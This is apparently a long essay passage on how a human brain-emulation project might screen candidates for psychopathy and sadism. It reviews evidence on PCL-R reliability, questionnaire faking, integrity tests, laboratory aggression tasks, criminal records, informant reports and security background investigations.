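In research, the ICC for the PCL-R total score ranges from 0.86 to 0.94, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Researchers get these figures by training their raters and replacing unreliable ones. Agreement is often lower in ordinary practice. Miller, Kimonis and colleagues report an ICC of 0.60 for the PCL-R in hearings over whether to keep sex offenders confined after their sentences, in *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator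 proceedings*. The Static-99, a checklist of facts such as age and past convictions, reached 0.78 in the same cases. PCL-R scores from 102 Canadian criminal cases had an ICC of 0.59. In Belgium, the ICC was 0.42 for 74 men scored by both prisons and hospitals.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, which includes both real differences between people and measurement error. An ICC of 0.90 then means a single score is typically off by about 2.5 points. With an ICC of 0.60, the typical error is about 5 points, so someone whose true score is 32 could easily get a 27.

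Errors that favor one side are more worrying than random ones. In an early study of sex offender trials, experts hired by opposing sides had an ICC of only 0.39. Palo Alto University reports that prosecution experts gave the men an average score of about 24, while defense experts gave the same men about 18. Lawyers might have picked experts who already leaned their way, so the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues ran an experiment (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files and misled them about which side had hired them. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations in the largest comparison, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), and was larger for the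 PCL-R than for a more factual checklist.

An emulation project would be less protected from biased assessors than a court is, because a court hears from both sides, while the project would hire every assessor and might have a favorite candidate. It could pay one assessor to make the case for rejection, and have another score anonymized files without knowing who wanted the results. This would not remove the bias, but some of it would then favor rejection.

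Agreement in the field is not always poor. *Field inter-rater reliability of the psychopathy checklist–revised* compares scores from an Ontario intake prison with later scores from a treatment center and finds slightly better agreement than the test's developer, Robert Hare, had reported. Training seems to help. In a Texas study of 558 offenders, about 32% of the variation in total scores came from differences among the evaluators, but these differences were smaller among evaluators who had attended a training workshop.

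Assessors can agree closely with one another and still be inaccurate. Palo Alto University describes a comparison in which experienced clinicians varied more in their scoring than graduate students did, yet their scores predicted violence better. The clinicians had interviewed the offenders, while the students had only read the files. The clinicians may have asked better questions but also been more easily swayed by irrelevant impressions. A project that chose its assessors only for consistency could end up with the less perceptive ones.

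### A volunteer without a file

A fifty-year-old surgeon might manipulate her colleagues and feel no guilt, yet never have broken a law. Even if an assessor saw through her completely and gave her the maximum on all eight Factor 1 items, zeros on the rest would leave her with a total of 16. That is just over half the usual threshold of 30, and lower than the average score that defense experts gave the sex offenders in those trials.

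The assessor probably wouldn't detect her deception, either. Nobody has kept a file on her comparable to a prisoner's, so her account of her life would be the main evidence unless the project collected more. An assessor can still check dates and look for contradictions, but a candidate who has had months to prepare will have few.

A project could use the PCL-R's 12-item screening version, which depends less on a criminal record, or it could ignore the total and set its own cut-off for Factor 1. The second option is sensible, but Factor 1 ratings depend heavily on the assessor's judgment, and Palo Alto University reports that they are less reliable than Factor 2 ratings. Some researchers advise experts not to give courts a Factor 1 score without a compelling reason. Assessors would also have to treat charm as a symptom in candidates who, under Feygin and colleagues' proposal, had been encouraged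 to be friendly.

Asking candidates about ethics would not help much. According to Berg and colleagues, psychopaths usually reason about abstract moral problems as well as other people do, and in some studies better. They know the right answer but care less about it. Psychopaths are not unusually intelligent on average, but those who are more manipulative and charming tend to have somewhat higher IQs. Candidates with these traits may therefore be among those best able to prepare for an interview.

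### What questionnaires ask

Questionnaires let psychologists study people who have no prison file. Respondents rate how well statements about feelings and behavior describe them. The best-known psychopathy questionnaires include the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and the Levenson scale. They don't all measure the same thing. Correlations between total scores on different questionnaires range from 0.19 to 0.79, so someone could look psychopathic on one and ordinary on another.

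Screening results depend on which traits a scale includes. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. In one of the meta-analyses that Gillespie and colleagues collected, aggression correlated at 0.48 with meanness and 0.45 with disinhibition, but only 0.12 with boldness. A project that used the total score would penalize calm, adventurous people for boldness, which is only weakly correlated with aggression. Such people may be the ones who volunteer for something as strange as emulation, and a project might reasonably want some of them.

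Sadism scales have blunter items. The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale has ten, including "Hurting people is exciting." The Short Dark Tetrad has seven items on sadism and seven on each of the other three dark traits. The Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies includes "I enjoy hurting people", along with items on vicarious sadism, such as liking realistic blood in video games. Vicarious enjoyment is easier to admit to, but items about it also flag many harmless fans of violent entertainment.

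In Gillespie and colleagues' analysis, self-reported psychopathy had a correlation of 0.34 with dangerousness, compared with 0.21 for clinicians' ratings, but this may not mean that questionnaires are more accurate. One possible reason they give for the difference is that, in many questionnaire studies, people reported both their traits and their own aggression. A bully who lies about both will score low on both, which makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. Another is that clinicians mostly rate offenders, who differ less from one another in antisocial history than the public does, and this could lower the correlation for clinicians' ratings.

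Berg and colleagues say that questionnaires can detect psychopathy, contrary to common belief, and that total scores have moderate to high correlations with ratings from interviews and observers. That seems fair for total scores, and especially for the impulsive traits covered by Factor 2. Studies of offenders who took both kinds of test found correlations of 0.38 to 0.68 between questionnaires and Factor 2. For Factor 1, which covers callousness, some studies found that the two methods share less than 3% of their variance, a correlation below about 0.17. Some offenders may have hidden their callousness or not noticed it, and the clinicians' ratings could also have been wrong. A low questionnaire score is therefore very weak evidence about whether a skilled clinician would find the person callous.

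### Faking good

Anyone can tell what a questionnaire item such as "I enjoy hurting people" is about. Researchers measure how much people can distort their answers by asking one group to answer honestly and another to make the best possible impression, or by asking the same people to do both. Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones combined many such experiments in 1999 and found that people trying to make a good impression improved their scores on ordinary personality scales by roughly half a standard deviation to almost a whole one.

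Real applicants seem to fake less than people do when an experimenter tells them to. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and only about 0.1 higher on extraversion. Presumably some applicants were honest and some didn't know what the employer wanted. Candidates for emulation would have much more to gain than a job, and they would know from the project's publicity what it was looking for.

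Faking does little harm if everyone does it equally. Dangerous people answering honestly might score 1.68 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire than harmless people, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If every candidate lowers their score by the same amount, the operator can lower the cut-off to match without losing accuracy. But if dangerous candidates lower their scores by one standard deviation more than harmless ones do, sensitivity and specificity fall to about 63%. With a base rate of 1%, the residual risk rises from 0.25% to about 0.58%.

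A sadism questionnaire almost guarantees that some people will fake their scores by more than others. A kind person who answers honestly already scores near the bottom of the scale and can't go much lower. A sadist can get the same score by denying every statement, which leaves no cut-off that can separate the two.

Test designers try to catch fakers with validity scales. These often consist of improbable claims, such as never having told a lie or never having been annoyed by a friend, and someone who agrees with too many of them is probably faking. John Edens and colleagues tried this with the Psychopathic Personality Inventory in 2001. Students told to look good got lower psychopathy scores. The inventory's scale of unlikely virtues identified fakers moderately well but also misclassified a substantial number of people.

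There is more research on the MMPI-2, a long clinical questionnaire. Ruth Baer and Joshua Miller's 2002 meta-analysis found that people who were hiding problems differed from honest people by about 1.25 standard deviations on the validity scales, which are meant to detect such faking. A cut-off halfway between the two groups would classify about 73% of each correctly. Faking was harder to detect in some of the experiments, where people were told how the validity scales work. An intelligent candidate could easily find the same information, and would then admit to minor faults, such as losing his temper in traffic, and deny only the serious ones. A few honest candidates will also fail because they really are unusually good.

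It is less clear whether psychopathic people are better at faking. Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson found that offenders with psychopathic traits were especially good at falsifying their scores when they tried to make a good impression. But a 2013 meta-analysis by James Ray and colleagues found that people who report more psychopathic traits score slightly lower on faking-good scales. The two results may be compatible, because most people in the meta-analysis had little reason to hide anything, and callous people who don't care what a researcher thinks may not try to look good. People who successfully hid their psychopathic traits would also have been counted as having few of them. For candidates with a strong reason to lie, the experiment on deliberate faking is probably the better guide.

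Forced-choice questionnaires can make faking harder. People choose between statements that sound about equally good or bad, so they can't deny every fault. This works reasonably well for traits like ambition and tidiness. Cruelty is harder to test this way, because it is hard to find a statement that sounds as bad as enjoying other people's pain but is unrelated to cruelty.

On balance, a project should give candidates a questionnaire, because it costs almost nothing and some dangerous people will answer frankly. A high score is a good reason to reject a candidate, but a low score is only weak evidence that the candidate is safe.

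### Integrity tests for job applicants

Employers have the most experience of testing people who want to pass. Many use integrity tests, which are questionnaires meant to identify applicants who will steal, skip work, break rules or mistreat colleagues. In overt tests, applicants answer direct questions about theft and other misconduct, such as how common they think stealing is and whether a thief deserves a second chance. In personality-based tests, they answer questions about traits such as reliability and thrill-seeking, and the purpose is less obvious.

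Asking people whether they are honest works to some extent, partly because dishonest people tend to think that everybody steals, so they don't realize how their answers look. Cruel people might make a similar mistake. Someone who thinks that everyone secretly enjoys a rival's humiliation may not realize that saying so is revealing.

Researchers have argued for decades over how well these tests work. In 1993 Ones, Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt estimated a correlation of 0.41 with job performance, using a large collection of studies, many from test publishers. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues applied stricter standards, kept 104 studies, and estimated a correlation of only 0.15. The figure was 0.27 for studies by test publishers and 0.12 for other studies.

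Ones and colleagues replied that the stricter analysis had left out too much good evidence, and publishers also objected. Employers see later performance only for the people they hired, which can weaken a correlation, and part of the dispute was over how much to adjust for this. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many earlier estimates for hiring methods had adjusted too much. Their estimate for integrity tests was 0.31, between the two sides' figures. Their highest estimate for any method was 0.42, for structured interviews, in which every applicant is asked the same questions and scored in a standard way.

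Misconduct at work is a better proxy for dangerous dispositions than job performance, since a callous person may be excellent at the job. Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated an overall correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct, but the result depended heavily on the source of the misconduct data. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employment records, and 0.11 when other people reported it. Records miss a lot of misconduct, so the true value may well be higher than 0.15. But as already described, someone who lies on the test can also lie when reporting their own misconduct, which makes the self-report figure unreliable. If 0.15 is about right, the test accounts for only about 2% of the variation in recorded misconduct.

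Coaching makes tests with an obvious purpose less useful. In 1996 George Alliger, Scott Lilienfeld and Krystin Mitchell found that students could raise their scores on an overt integrity test by faking, and that coaching also raised scores. A personality-based test was more resistant to both. This suggests that a project should prefer questions with no obvious link to cruelty. It would then have to show that those questions predict cruelty in people whose conduct it can check, and nobody has done this for volunteers anything like the candidates.

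### Killing bugs and blasting noise

Laboratory tests give people an opportunity to hurt someone instead of asking whether they would. The best-known experiments on sadism are in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013). In the first, 71 psychology students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or putting up with ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They dropped a bug into the grinder, forced down the lid and heard a crunch, but a barrier kept the bugs away from the blades and none died.

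Nineteen students chose to kill the bugs, and another 19 chose to help kill them. Students with higher scores on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale tended to choose crueler jobs. Each additional standard deviation of sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing a crueler job, after the researchers adjusted for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. Disgust did not explain the choice. Among the students who scored high on sadism, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't.

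The result is suggestive but fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the main effect runs from almost no effect to a more than tenfold one, and the effect was not statistically significant without adjusting for gender and fear of bugs. The task would also make a strange screening test. More than half the students chose to kill bugs or help kill them, so that choice can't indicate anything very unusual. Buckels and colleagues deliberately offered no pleasant option, because most people would have taken it, so someone who hates cold water and cleaning toilets may have picked the bugs as the least bad job.

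In their second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. Before each round, they chose how loud a blast of noise the opponent would get for losing, from nothing to 90 decibels. When they won, they could hold down the blast button for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could blast the opponent right away, while others first had to do a boring task, counting how many times a letter appeared in nonsense text.

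When blasting was easy, the strength of the blasts correlated with both sadism (0.57) and psychopathy (0.62). When blasting required work, the number of times students did the work correlated with sadism (0.40), but its correlation with psychopathy (0.22) was not statistically significant. Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will go to some trouble to hurt an innocent person, which fits the idea that a sadist wants the suffering itself. This difference would be important if it held up, but the evidence for it is thin. Once the analysis included the other dark traits, the effect of sadism was marginal (p = 0.08). The published degrees of freedom also imply that this analysis used only about 27 of the 39 students in the group. With so few people, the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

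Later work supports the link between sadism and aggression more firmly. In 2019 David Chester and colleagues reported eight studies with 2,255 participants. Sadism predicted aggression both against people who had provoked the participant and against people who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for impulsiveness and other dark traits. Sadistic people enjoyed the aggression more, particularly if they believed the victim had suffered, but they felt worse afterwards. These studies don't confirm the result of the bug experiment, because they used different tasks.

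The correlations in Buckels and colleagues' noise experiment are probably too high. *Laboratory Aggression and Personality Traits* (Hyatt, Zeichner and Miller, 2019) combined studies of this kind. Gillespie and colleagues cite it for a correlation of 0.23 between self-reported psychopathy and aggression in the laboratory, based on 24 results and 1,998 people. Researchers also score the noise task inconsistently. The psychologist Malte Elson found that 130 publications using the task had turned the blasts into a measure of aggression in 157 different ways. Some researchers average the loudness, some multiply it by duration and some count only the loudest blasts, so the choice of method may determine whether someone looks cruel or average.

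### Aggression outside the laboratory

Ethics committees will not let researchers give volunteers a real chance to injure someone. *A conceptual review of lab-based aggression paradigms* concludes that only very mildly harmful aggression is feasible to study in a laboratory. Kjaervik et al. (2024) also say that the ban on serious harm limits what such tasks can measure, and that researchers often argue about whether the tasks are valid. Blasting a stranger with unpleasant noise is far less harmful than torture, and most people who would do it would never do anything worse.

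Defenders of these tasks reply that the results match patterns seen in real violence. Provocation and alcohol make people more aggressive both inside and outside the laboratory, and people with aggressive personalities are more aggressive in both settings. That is a good argument for using the tasks to study the causes of aggression, but it doesn't show that choosing the loudest blast predicts which students will later hit someone.

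Some studies have tested people with a record of violence. In the 1990s Don Cherek and colleagues used a task in which people earn money by pressing one button and can press another to take money from a fictitious partner, who appears to be taking money from them. Men on parole for violent crimes took money more often than men on parole for nonviolent ones. This is some of the better evidence that laboratory aggression is related to conduct elsewhere, but the samples were small. The task also measures retaliation, so it might miss a callous person with enough self-control not to retaliate over small sums.

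A candidate for emulation would also be much harder to fool than a first-year student earning course credit. The experiments with hidden opponents and bug grinders are famous. A candidate who had read about them would suspect that the victim was imaginary, and would choose to clean toilets rather than grind bugs. Even a candidate who had never heard of them would know that the project's staff were watching.

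Tests of ability look more promising, because it is hard to fake an ability one lacks. In laboratory studies, psychopaths are consistently worse at learning to hold back a response that leads to punishment. A screening test based on this wouldn't require candidates to admit anything. But Berg and colleagues point out that psychopaths can learn from punishment when they have a reason to, such as the risk of losing money. Candidates for emulation would also have a strong reason, because failing the test could lose them a chance at immortality.

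Virtual reality might allow tests in more realistic situations without real victims. *Future Directions in Aggression Research* (Hernandez Pena et al., 2026) suggests virtual reality, video games, social media analysis and repeated measurements in daily life as ways around the limits of questionnaires and laboratory tasks. A project could put a candidate in charge of a simulated settlement for weeks and observe how they treated its inhabitants when no one seemed to be watching. But many kind people are ruthless in video games because they know that nobody gets hurt. If the simulated people were convincing enough to make candidates doubt this, the project would have to consider whether the simulated people could in fact be hurt.

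## Evidence from life records and people who know the candidate

A fifty-year-old candidate has had decades of chances to hit a partner, cheat a friend or bully a subordinate. Courts, employers and doctors recorded some of what he did, and people who were there remember more. He may lie about his past now, but most of it happened before anyone thought of emulating him, so he couldn't have been behaving well just to pass the screening.

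### What past conduct predicts

Violence is concentrated in a small part of the population. In *The 1 % of the population*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used linked national registers to count convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004 among nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. Only 3.9% had any. The 24,342 people with three or more, 1.0% of the group, accounted for 63.2% of the 234,383 convictions. The study counted threats and arson as violent crimes, but not sexual offenses.

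The more violent convictions people had, the more likely they were to get another. Of the people with one violent conviction, 44% got a second. Of those with two, 59% got a third, and the figure rose to about 90% after eleven. An emulation project would therefore have good reason to reject anyone with even one violent conviction, and it would lose only about 4% of a pool that resembled the Swedish public.

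Medical files would be a poor substitute. Only about 10% of the people with three or more violent convictions had a hospital diagnosis of a personality disorder, although the register covered only inpatients and so missed milder cases.

The Swedish figures also show the limits of a record check. About 40% of the violent convictions were the offender's first, so in those cases a check the day before the offense would have found no violent conviction. Older candidates have had more time to build up a record, but a third of the offenders were 24 or older at their first violent conviction.

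The Dunedin study, in New Zealand, started much earlier in life. It has followed 1,037 people born in one city in 1972 and 1973, and 94% of those still alive took part at age 45 (Carlisi, Moffitt and colleagues, 2020, *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure*). When the participants were between 7 and 26, researchers repeatedly collected reports from them and from people who knew them of fighting, bullying, destroying property, lying, stealing and truancy. The researchers then used a statistical model to group the participants by how this behavior changed over time.

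*Life-Course Persistent Antisocial Behavior and Accelerated Biological Aging* reports that, of the people studied at 45, about 9% had behaved badly from childhood into adulthood, 19% mainly in adolescence and 22% only in childhood, while 50% had never caused much trouble. Police records provided a check on these groups. Between the ages of 26 and 38, the persistent group averaged 5.3 convictions per person, compared with 1.1 in the adolescent group and 0.31 in the group that had never caused much trouble.

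This seventeenfold difference between the top and bottom groups rests partly on informants' reports of bullying and lying, which are usually not crimes. But the quiet group was so large that it had about a third as many convictions in total as the persistent group.

A bad record from childhood alone means much less. In Dunedin, people whose antisocial behavior stopped after childhood outnumbered those who carried on by more than two to one. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* notes a similar group in several later cohorts. *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior* reports that in a British cohort born in 1970, antisocial behavior that ended in childhood had no strong link to a bad outcome at 46. The paper also covers women, for whom early trouble was associated more with distress than with convictions. *Good character*,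 a paper on the character tests that governments set for citizenship, warns that a rigid formula based on old offenses would not reliably separate persistent offenders from people who went wrong as teenagers. An emulation project needs few people, so it can tolerate wrongly rejecting some better than a government can, but it would gain little by rejecting someone for a fight at school.

### What a clean record at fifty is worth

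The best evidence on older people comes from the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which began in 1961 with 411 boys aged eight and nine, nearly all from working-class families in one part of South London. Researchers interviewed them up to nine times by the age of 48, and also talked to their parents, teachers and partners. Farrington, Coid and colleagues (2006) report in *Criminal Careers Up to Age 50 and Life Success* that 41% of the men had a conviction by age 50. As in Sweden, a few men did much of the offending, with 7% accounting for half of all convictions up to age 56 (*Offending from Childhood to Late Middle Age*).

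*Contemporary Developments in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development* (Jolliffe, Gaffney and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 of the 371 men still at risk received convictions between the ages of 50 and 61. More than half of the convictions were for assault, threats or sex offenses. Only two of the 31 had never had a conviction before. Roughly 220 men must have reached 50 with a clean record, so fewer than 1% of them acquired a conviction in the next eleven years, compared with nearly one in five of the others.

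*Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents* (Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe, 2023) reports that, in the same cohort, the chance of a new conviction was 19% even after 15 years without one. A project therefore shouldn't assume that a man convicted of assault at 30 is as safe at 50 as someone with no record.

But a man with no convictions may still have committed crimes. When interviewers asked the men about their own offending, 94% admitted committing at least one of eight kinds of offense by age 47, while only 31% had been convicted of one. *Self-Reported and Official Offending from Age 10 to Age 56* reports 38 admitted offenses for every conviction. Many of these offenses were presumably minor. But when researchers interviewed 30 of the men again at about 70, 11 admitted an offense in the past five years. The offenses included kicking, punching and threatening people,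 as well as serious drug use. The researchers had chosen which men to contact partly by the length of their criminal careers, so the share among ordinary men of that age is probably lower.

*Scaling Up From Convictions to Self-Reported Offending* (Theobald, Farrington and colleagues, 2014) found 22 admitted offenses for every conviction in a Pittsburgh cohort. Serious violence is more likely to leave a record. Farrington and colleagues report that 150 of the 323 boys in this cohort who admitted theft or violence (46%) had no conviction by age 24, compared with only 21% of those who admitted the more serious kinds of violence.

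These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a record check could help. Suppose that 1% of candidates are dangerous, and that 79% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the harmless ones have a violent conviction. Rejecting everyone with a violent conviction would cut the residual risk to about 0.22%. That is slightly better than the 80% test in the earlier example, and the check would turn away far fewer harmless people. But if the dangerous candidates are mostly callous people with good self-control, and only 10% of them have a conviction, the residual risk would be about 0.94%, so the check would barely reduce the original 1% risk.

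### What never reaches a court

People who apply to an emulation project may well be the kind who rarely get caught. Farrington and colleagues compared 126 London boys who admitted offenses between ages 10 and 18 but had no conviction by 26 with 120 who had been convicted by then. The boys without convictions had committed fewer and less serious offenses, so a clean record is some evidence of good conduct. But they had also done better at school, took fewer risks, and more often came from unbroken families whose parents had no convictions, so a clean record is weaker evidence in a well-educated person from a stable home. The comparison covered five offenses, all theft, burglary or vandalism, and it is unclear whether the same holds for violence.

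Race also affects who gets a record. Among the Pittsburgh boys who admitted offenses, 62% of the African American boys had a conviction, compared with 42% of the white boys. In a Seattle cohort of 808 people, African Americans were more likely to face charges for violent and drug offenses, even after researchers controlled for how often participants said they had offended. A project that relied on convictions would be unfair to black candidates and too lenient with white ones.

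Planning helps offenders too. Farrington and colleagues describe a 1985 survey of more than 11,000 prisoners in three American states, which identified a group who committed crimes at high rates but were seldom arrested. These men planned more carefully than other prisoners, for instance by following victims to a safe place before robbing them, and were less likely to use heroin. Because the survey covered only prisoners, it missed anyone who planned well enough to stay out of prison.

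Violence at home is easy to hide. In a survey of 42,000 women that the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights published in 2014, only 14% of those who had suffered violence from a partner had reported the most serious incident to the police. Reporting seems more common in the United States. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that victims reported 56% of nonfatal domestic violence between 2006 and 2015, but the police made an arrest or brought charges in only 39% of the reported cases. That comes to about 22% of all incidents, and not every charge leads to a conviction.

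Much cruelty is legal. A manager can humiliate his staff every day for twenty years without committing a crime. An executive can keep selling a product he knows injures people, and if the case reaches court, the company may only pay a fine. A copy would also have more opportunity for this kind of harm than for any other, since it would probably start out as somebody's employee or boss.

Besides convictions, a project could check lawsuits, protective orders, complaints to licensing boards and formal grievances at work, which all concern harm that may never have led to a prosecution. If a manager's subordinates kept quitting, the personnel files should show it. Nobody seems to have tested how well any of this predicts cruelty, but it is cheap to collect. Investigators would also have to search in every country where the candidate has lived. *Genetics and Crime* explains that even the Dunedin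 researchers depended on the New Zealand police computer, which included Australian convictions only if someone had passed them on.

### Psychopathic people without convictions

Psychologists use the term "successful psychopaths" for people with marked psychopathic traits who do well in life, or at least stay out of prison. A record check is most likely to miss these candidates, and there is little research on them. *Successful Psychopathy*, a 2015 status report, described the rigorous evidence that psychopathic traits bring success as "minimal". *A systematic review on the current conceptualisations of successful psychopathy* (Wallace, Fido and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers still hadn't agreed on a definition.

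Early studies counted a man with psychopathic traits as successful if he had escaped conviction. In 2001 Sharon Ishikawa and colleagues recruited men through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and found 13 psychopathic men without convictions and 16 with them. When the men had to give a speech about their own faults, heart rates rose more in the unconvicted psychopaths than in the convicted psychopaths or ordinary men. The unconvicted psychopaths also did better on a test of flexible thinking. If this is right, a screening test based on the weak stress response often reported in prisoners would miss the unconvicted psychopaths it was meant to catch. But it is hard to conclude much from 13 men, and men who take temporary jobs are not especially successful in other ways.

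PsyPost's *Is the successful psychopath a myth or reality* treats a study of 29 people as evidence against one of the field's three main theories, that successful psychopaths simply have a milder form of the same condition. Relying on such a small sample to challenge a main theory suggests that the research is thin.

As described earlier, brain scan studies of people without convictions have produced conflicting results, and two more papers don't resolve the conflict. *Born this way?* describes a study that found less gray matter only in psychopathic people with arrest records. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* suggests that some people may have a compensating strength that lets them override antisocial impulses.

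More recent work defines success by traits and achievements, which makes it even less useful for screening. *The development and validation of the successful psychopathy scale* (Wallace, Fido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire because no validated measure existed. For *Successful Psychopathy Predicts Variation in Ambition and Motivations for Life Success*, Wallace, Cunningham and Fido (2026) gave a 30-item version to 224 British adults, 83% of them women, whom they recruited through their own professional networks. Scores correlated at 0.38 with ambition and 0.33 with valuing status and wealth.

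Part of this is true by construction, because one of the items is "I am motivated by financial gains" and people who agree with it will tend to say that they value money. The study did not check anyone's record or select people with marked psychopathic traits, so it provides very little evidence about dangerous people, though it may provide some about ambitious ones.

Research on adolescents hints at how such people might develop. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes a group who stayed callous over time but had few conduct problems. They were low on anxiety and reactive aggression, and the paper suggests that good control of their emotions and behavior may have kept them out of trouble. For screening, it matters most whether they go on to harm people in less visible ways, and finding out would take decades of follow-up.

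In 2010 Stephanie Mullins-Sweatt and colleagues asked psychologists and lawyers to describe a successful psychopath they had known. The people they described were as callous and dishonest as textbook psychopaths, but also competent and self-disciplined. Nobody tested these people for psychopathy, so some may only have been disliked. Still, the study suggests that those around such people can recognize them even if they have no record.

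### What informants can add

Informants are useful mainly because they have seen the candidate when he wasn't trying to impress a psychologist. In 2010 Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined many studies and found that family and friends judge personality much more accurately than strangers do. Ratings by other people also predicted job performance better than people's ratings of themselves did.

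There is less research on dark traits. Joshua Miller and colleagues reported in 2011 that people's own accounts of their psychopathic traits agreed moderately well with informants' accounts, with little sign that they lacked self-knowledge, as psychopaths are known to. This supports the use of questionnaires, but the participants had nothing to gain by lying. Emulation candidates' accounts would probably agree less well with informants', and a large gap between a candidate's account and everyone else's would be a reason for concern.

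No study seems to rank informants by how well they detect callousness or sadism, so a project would have to rely on common sense. Partners see how a candidate behaves when tired, jealous or drunk. Siblings can describe the years before he learned to hide things. Subordinates may be the most valuable of the three, because they have seen how he treats people who can't retaliate, and a copy in charge of other emulations would have many such people under it.

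A candidate's superiors are probably less useful informants. In 2010 Paul Babiak and colleagues studied 203 managers and other professionals whose companies had picked them for development programs. The more psychopathic ones had a reputation for creativity, strategic thinking and communication, but poor ratings for teamwork, management skill and achievements. Some were still moving up in their companies. An investigator should therefore ask what happened to the people who worked for a candidate, not what impression he makes.

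People who have known the candidate for years are also better informants than recent acquaintances, because charm wears off. In a 1998 study, Delroy Paulhus had groups of students meet weekly. Those with an inflated view of themselves made a good impression at the first meeting, but by the seventh the others had come to dislike them.

But candidates choose their friends, and they will choose their referees too if the project lets them. Daniel Leising and colleagues showed in 2010 that people tend to nominate informants who like them, and that informants who like someone describe them too favorably. Glowing letters from referees the candidate chose therefore show only that those referees like the candidate.

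Fear is a worse problem with powerful candidates. Clare_Diane, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who has written about measuring malevolence, makes this point about 360-degree reviews, in which a person's superiors, peers and subordinates all rate them. Raters will leave things out if they think the person could identify them and take revenge. She would trust the method more for people without power, but even then a very narcissistic person may have devoted followers whose praise outweighs the complaints. She suggests guaranteeing anonymity as far as possible and having the results read by people who know that narcissists tend to divide opinion.

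Averaging the ratings would be a mistake for the same reason. If nine colleagues adore a candidate and two are frightened of him, the average looks fine, but the project should focus on the two who are frightened. People who report bad behavior might be lying. Former spouses can be bitter, and a rival may want to keep the candidate from being copied a million times. To check their accounts, an investigator can ask for dates, witnesses and messages, and look for people who don't know each other but describe the same behavior.

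Althaus and Baumann's worry about bribery also seems more serious here than in ordinary hiring, because a candidate who expects to run half the economy can promise his friends a great deal. But bribing thirty people would be hard, especially if the candidate doesn't know which thirty the project will approach.

### How a security background investigation works

The United States government already does a similar check on people who need a top-secret clearance. The applicant fills in a form that covers about ten years of homes, jobs and schools, along with relatives, foreign contacts, arrests, drug use, debts and some mental health history. Lying on the form is a crime. Investigators then check fingerprints against FBI files and search police, court, credit, school and employment records.

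An investigator next interviews the applicant about anything that looks odd, then talks to people who know the applicant. The applicant lists some of these people, but the investigator has to find others independently, often by asking interviewees for more names. This partly solves the problem of hand-picked referees. Some agencies add a polygraph test.

Finally, an official called an adjudicator compares the results with 13 published guidelines covering subjects such as foreign influence, debt, alcohol and criminal conduct. The guideline on psychological conditions lists violent, manipulative, deceitful and exploitative behavior as possible grounds for concern, so the system can take dark traits into account. But it is mainly designed to find people who might leak secrets or be blackmailed. After the decision, computers keep checking for new arrests and debts.

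Nobody outside the government knows how accurate this screening is, and probably nobody inside does either. The agencies don't publish how many dangerous people pass, and they could hardly find out, since a spy or bully who is never caught looks like someone who was rightly cleared. There is some evidence on whether investigators complete the required steps. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office estimated that 87% of about 3,500 top-secret investigations for the Defense Department lacked at least one required document. Proof of employment and interviews with enough social references were often missing.

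Worse, the Justice Department accused the largest private contractor of submitting at least 665,000 investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012 without the required quality review. That was about 40% of its work in that period. The company was under pressure to meet targets, as an emulation project with impatient investors might be. But a project with ten finalists could spend a year on each.

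Clare_Diane points to another method that some police forces use, the covert integrity test. For example, a stranger might hand an officer a wallet full of cash, without the officer knowing it is a test, to see whether all of it reaches the station. A project could test a candidate in a similar way months before the formal assessment, perhaps with an actor playing a clumsy waiter or a confused old man. This would be expensive, and candidates would have to give general consent in advance. Knowing they might be tested, they would behave better for a while, but few people could keep this up with everyone they met.

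### Records compared with scans and questionnaires

The Dunedin study has data on both conduct and brain structure for the same people, so the two can be compared unusually directly. Carlisi and colleagues scanned 672 participants at age 45, including 80 from the persistently antisocial group and 441 from the group that had caused little trouble. The antisocial group's cortex had about 3% less surface area on average, a gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 57% of each group correctly. By comparison, the two groups had differed seventeenfold in convictions.

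The comparison is somewhat biased toward records, because the researchers had defined the groups by conduct. The brain difference could also be a result of an antisocial life, since nobody had scanned the participants as children. It also runs in the opposite direction from the large American study of prisoners, in which the more psychopathic men had more surface area. Someone could make a fair guess about a participant's next twelve years from their behavior up to age 26 alone, but could do little better than chance from the scan alone.

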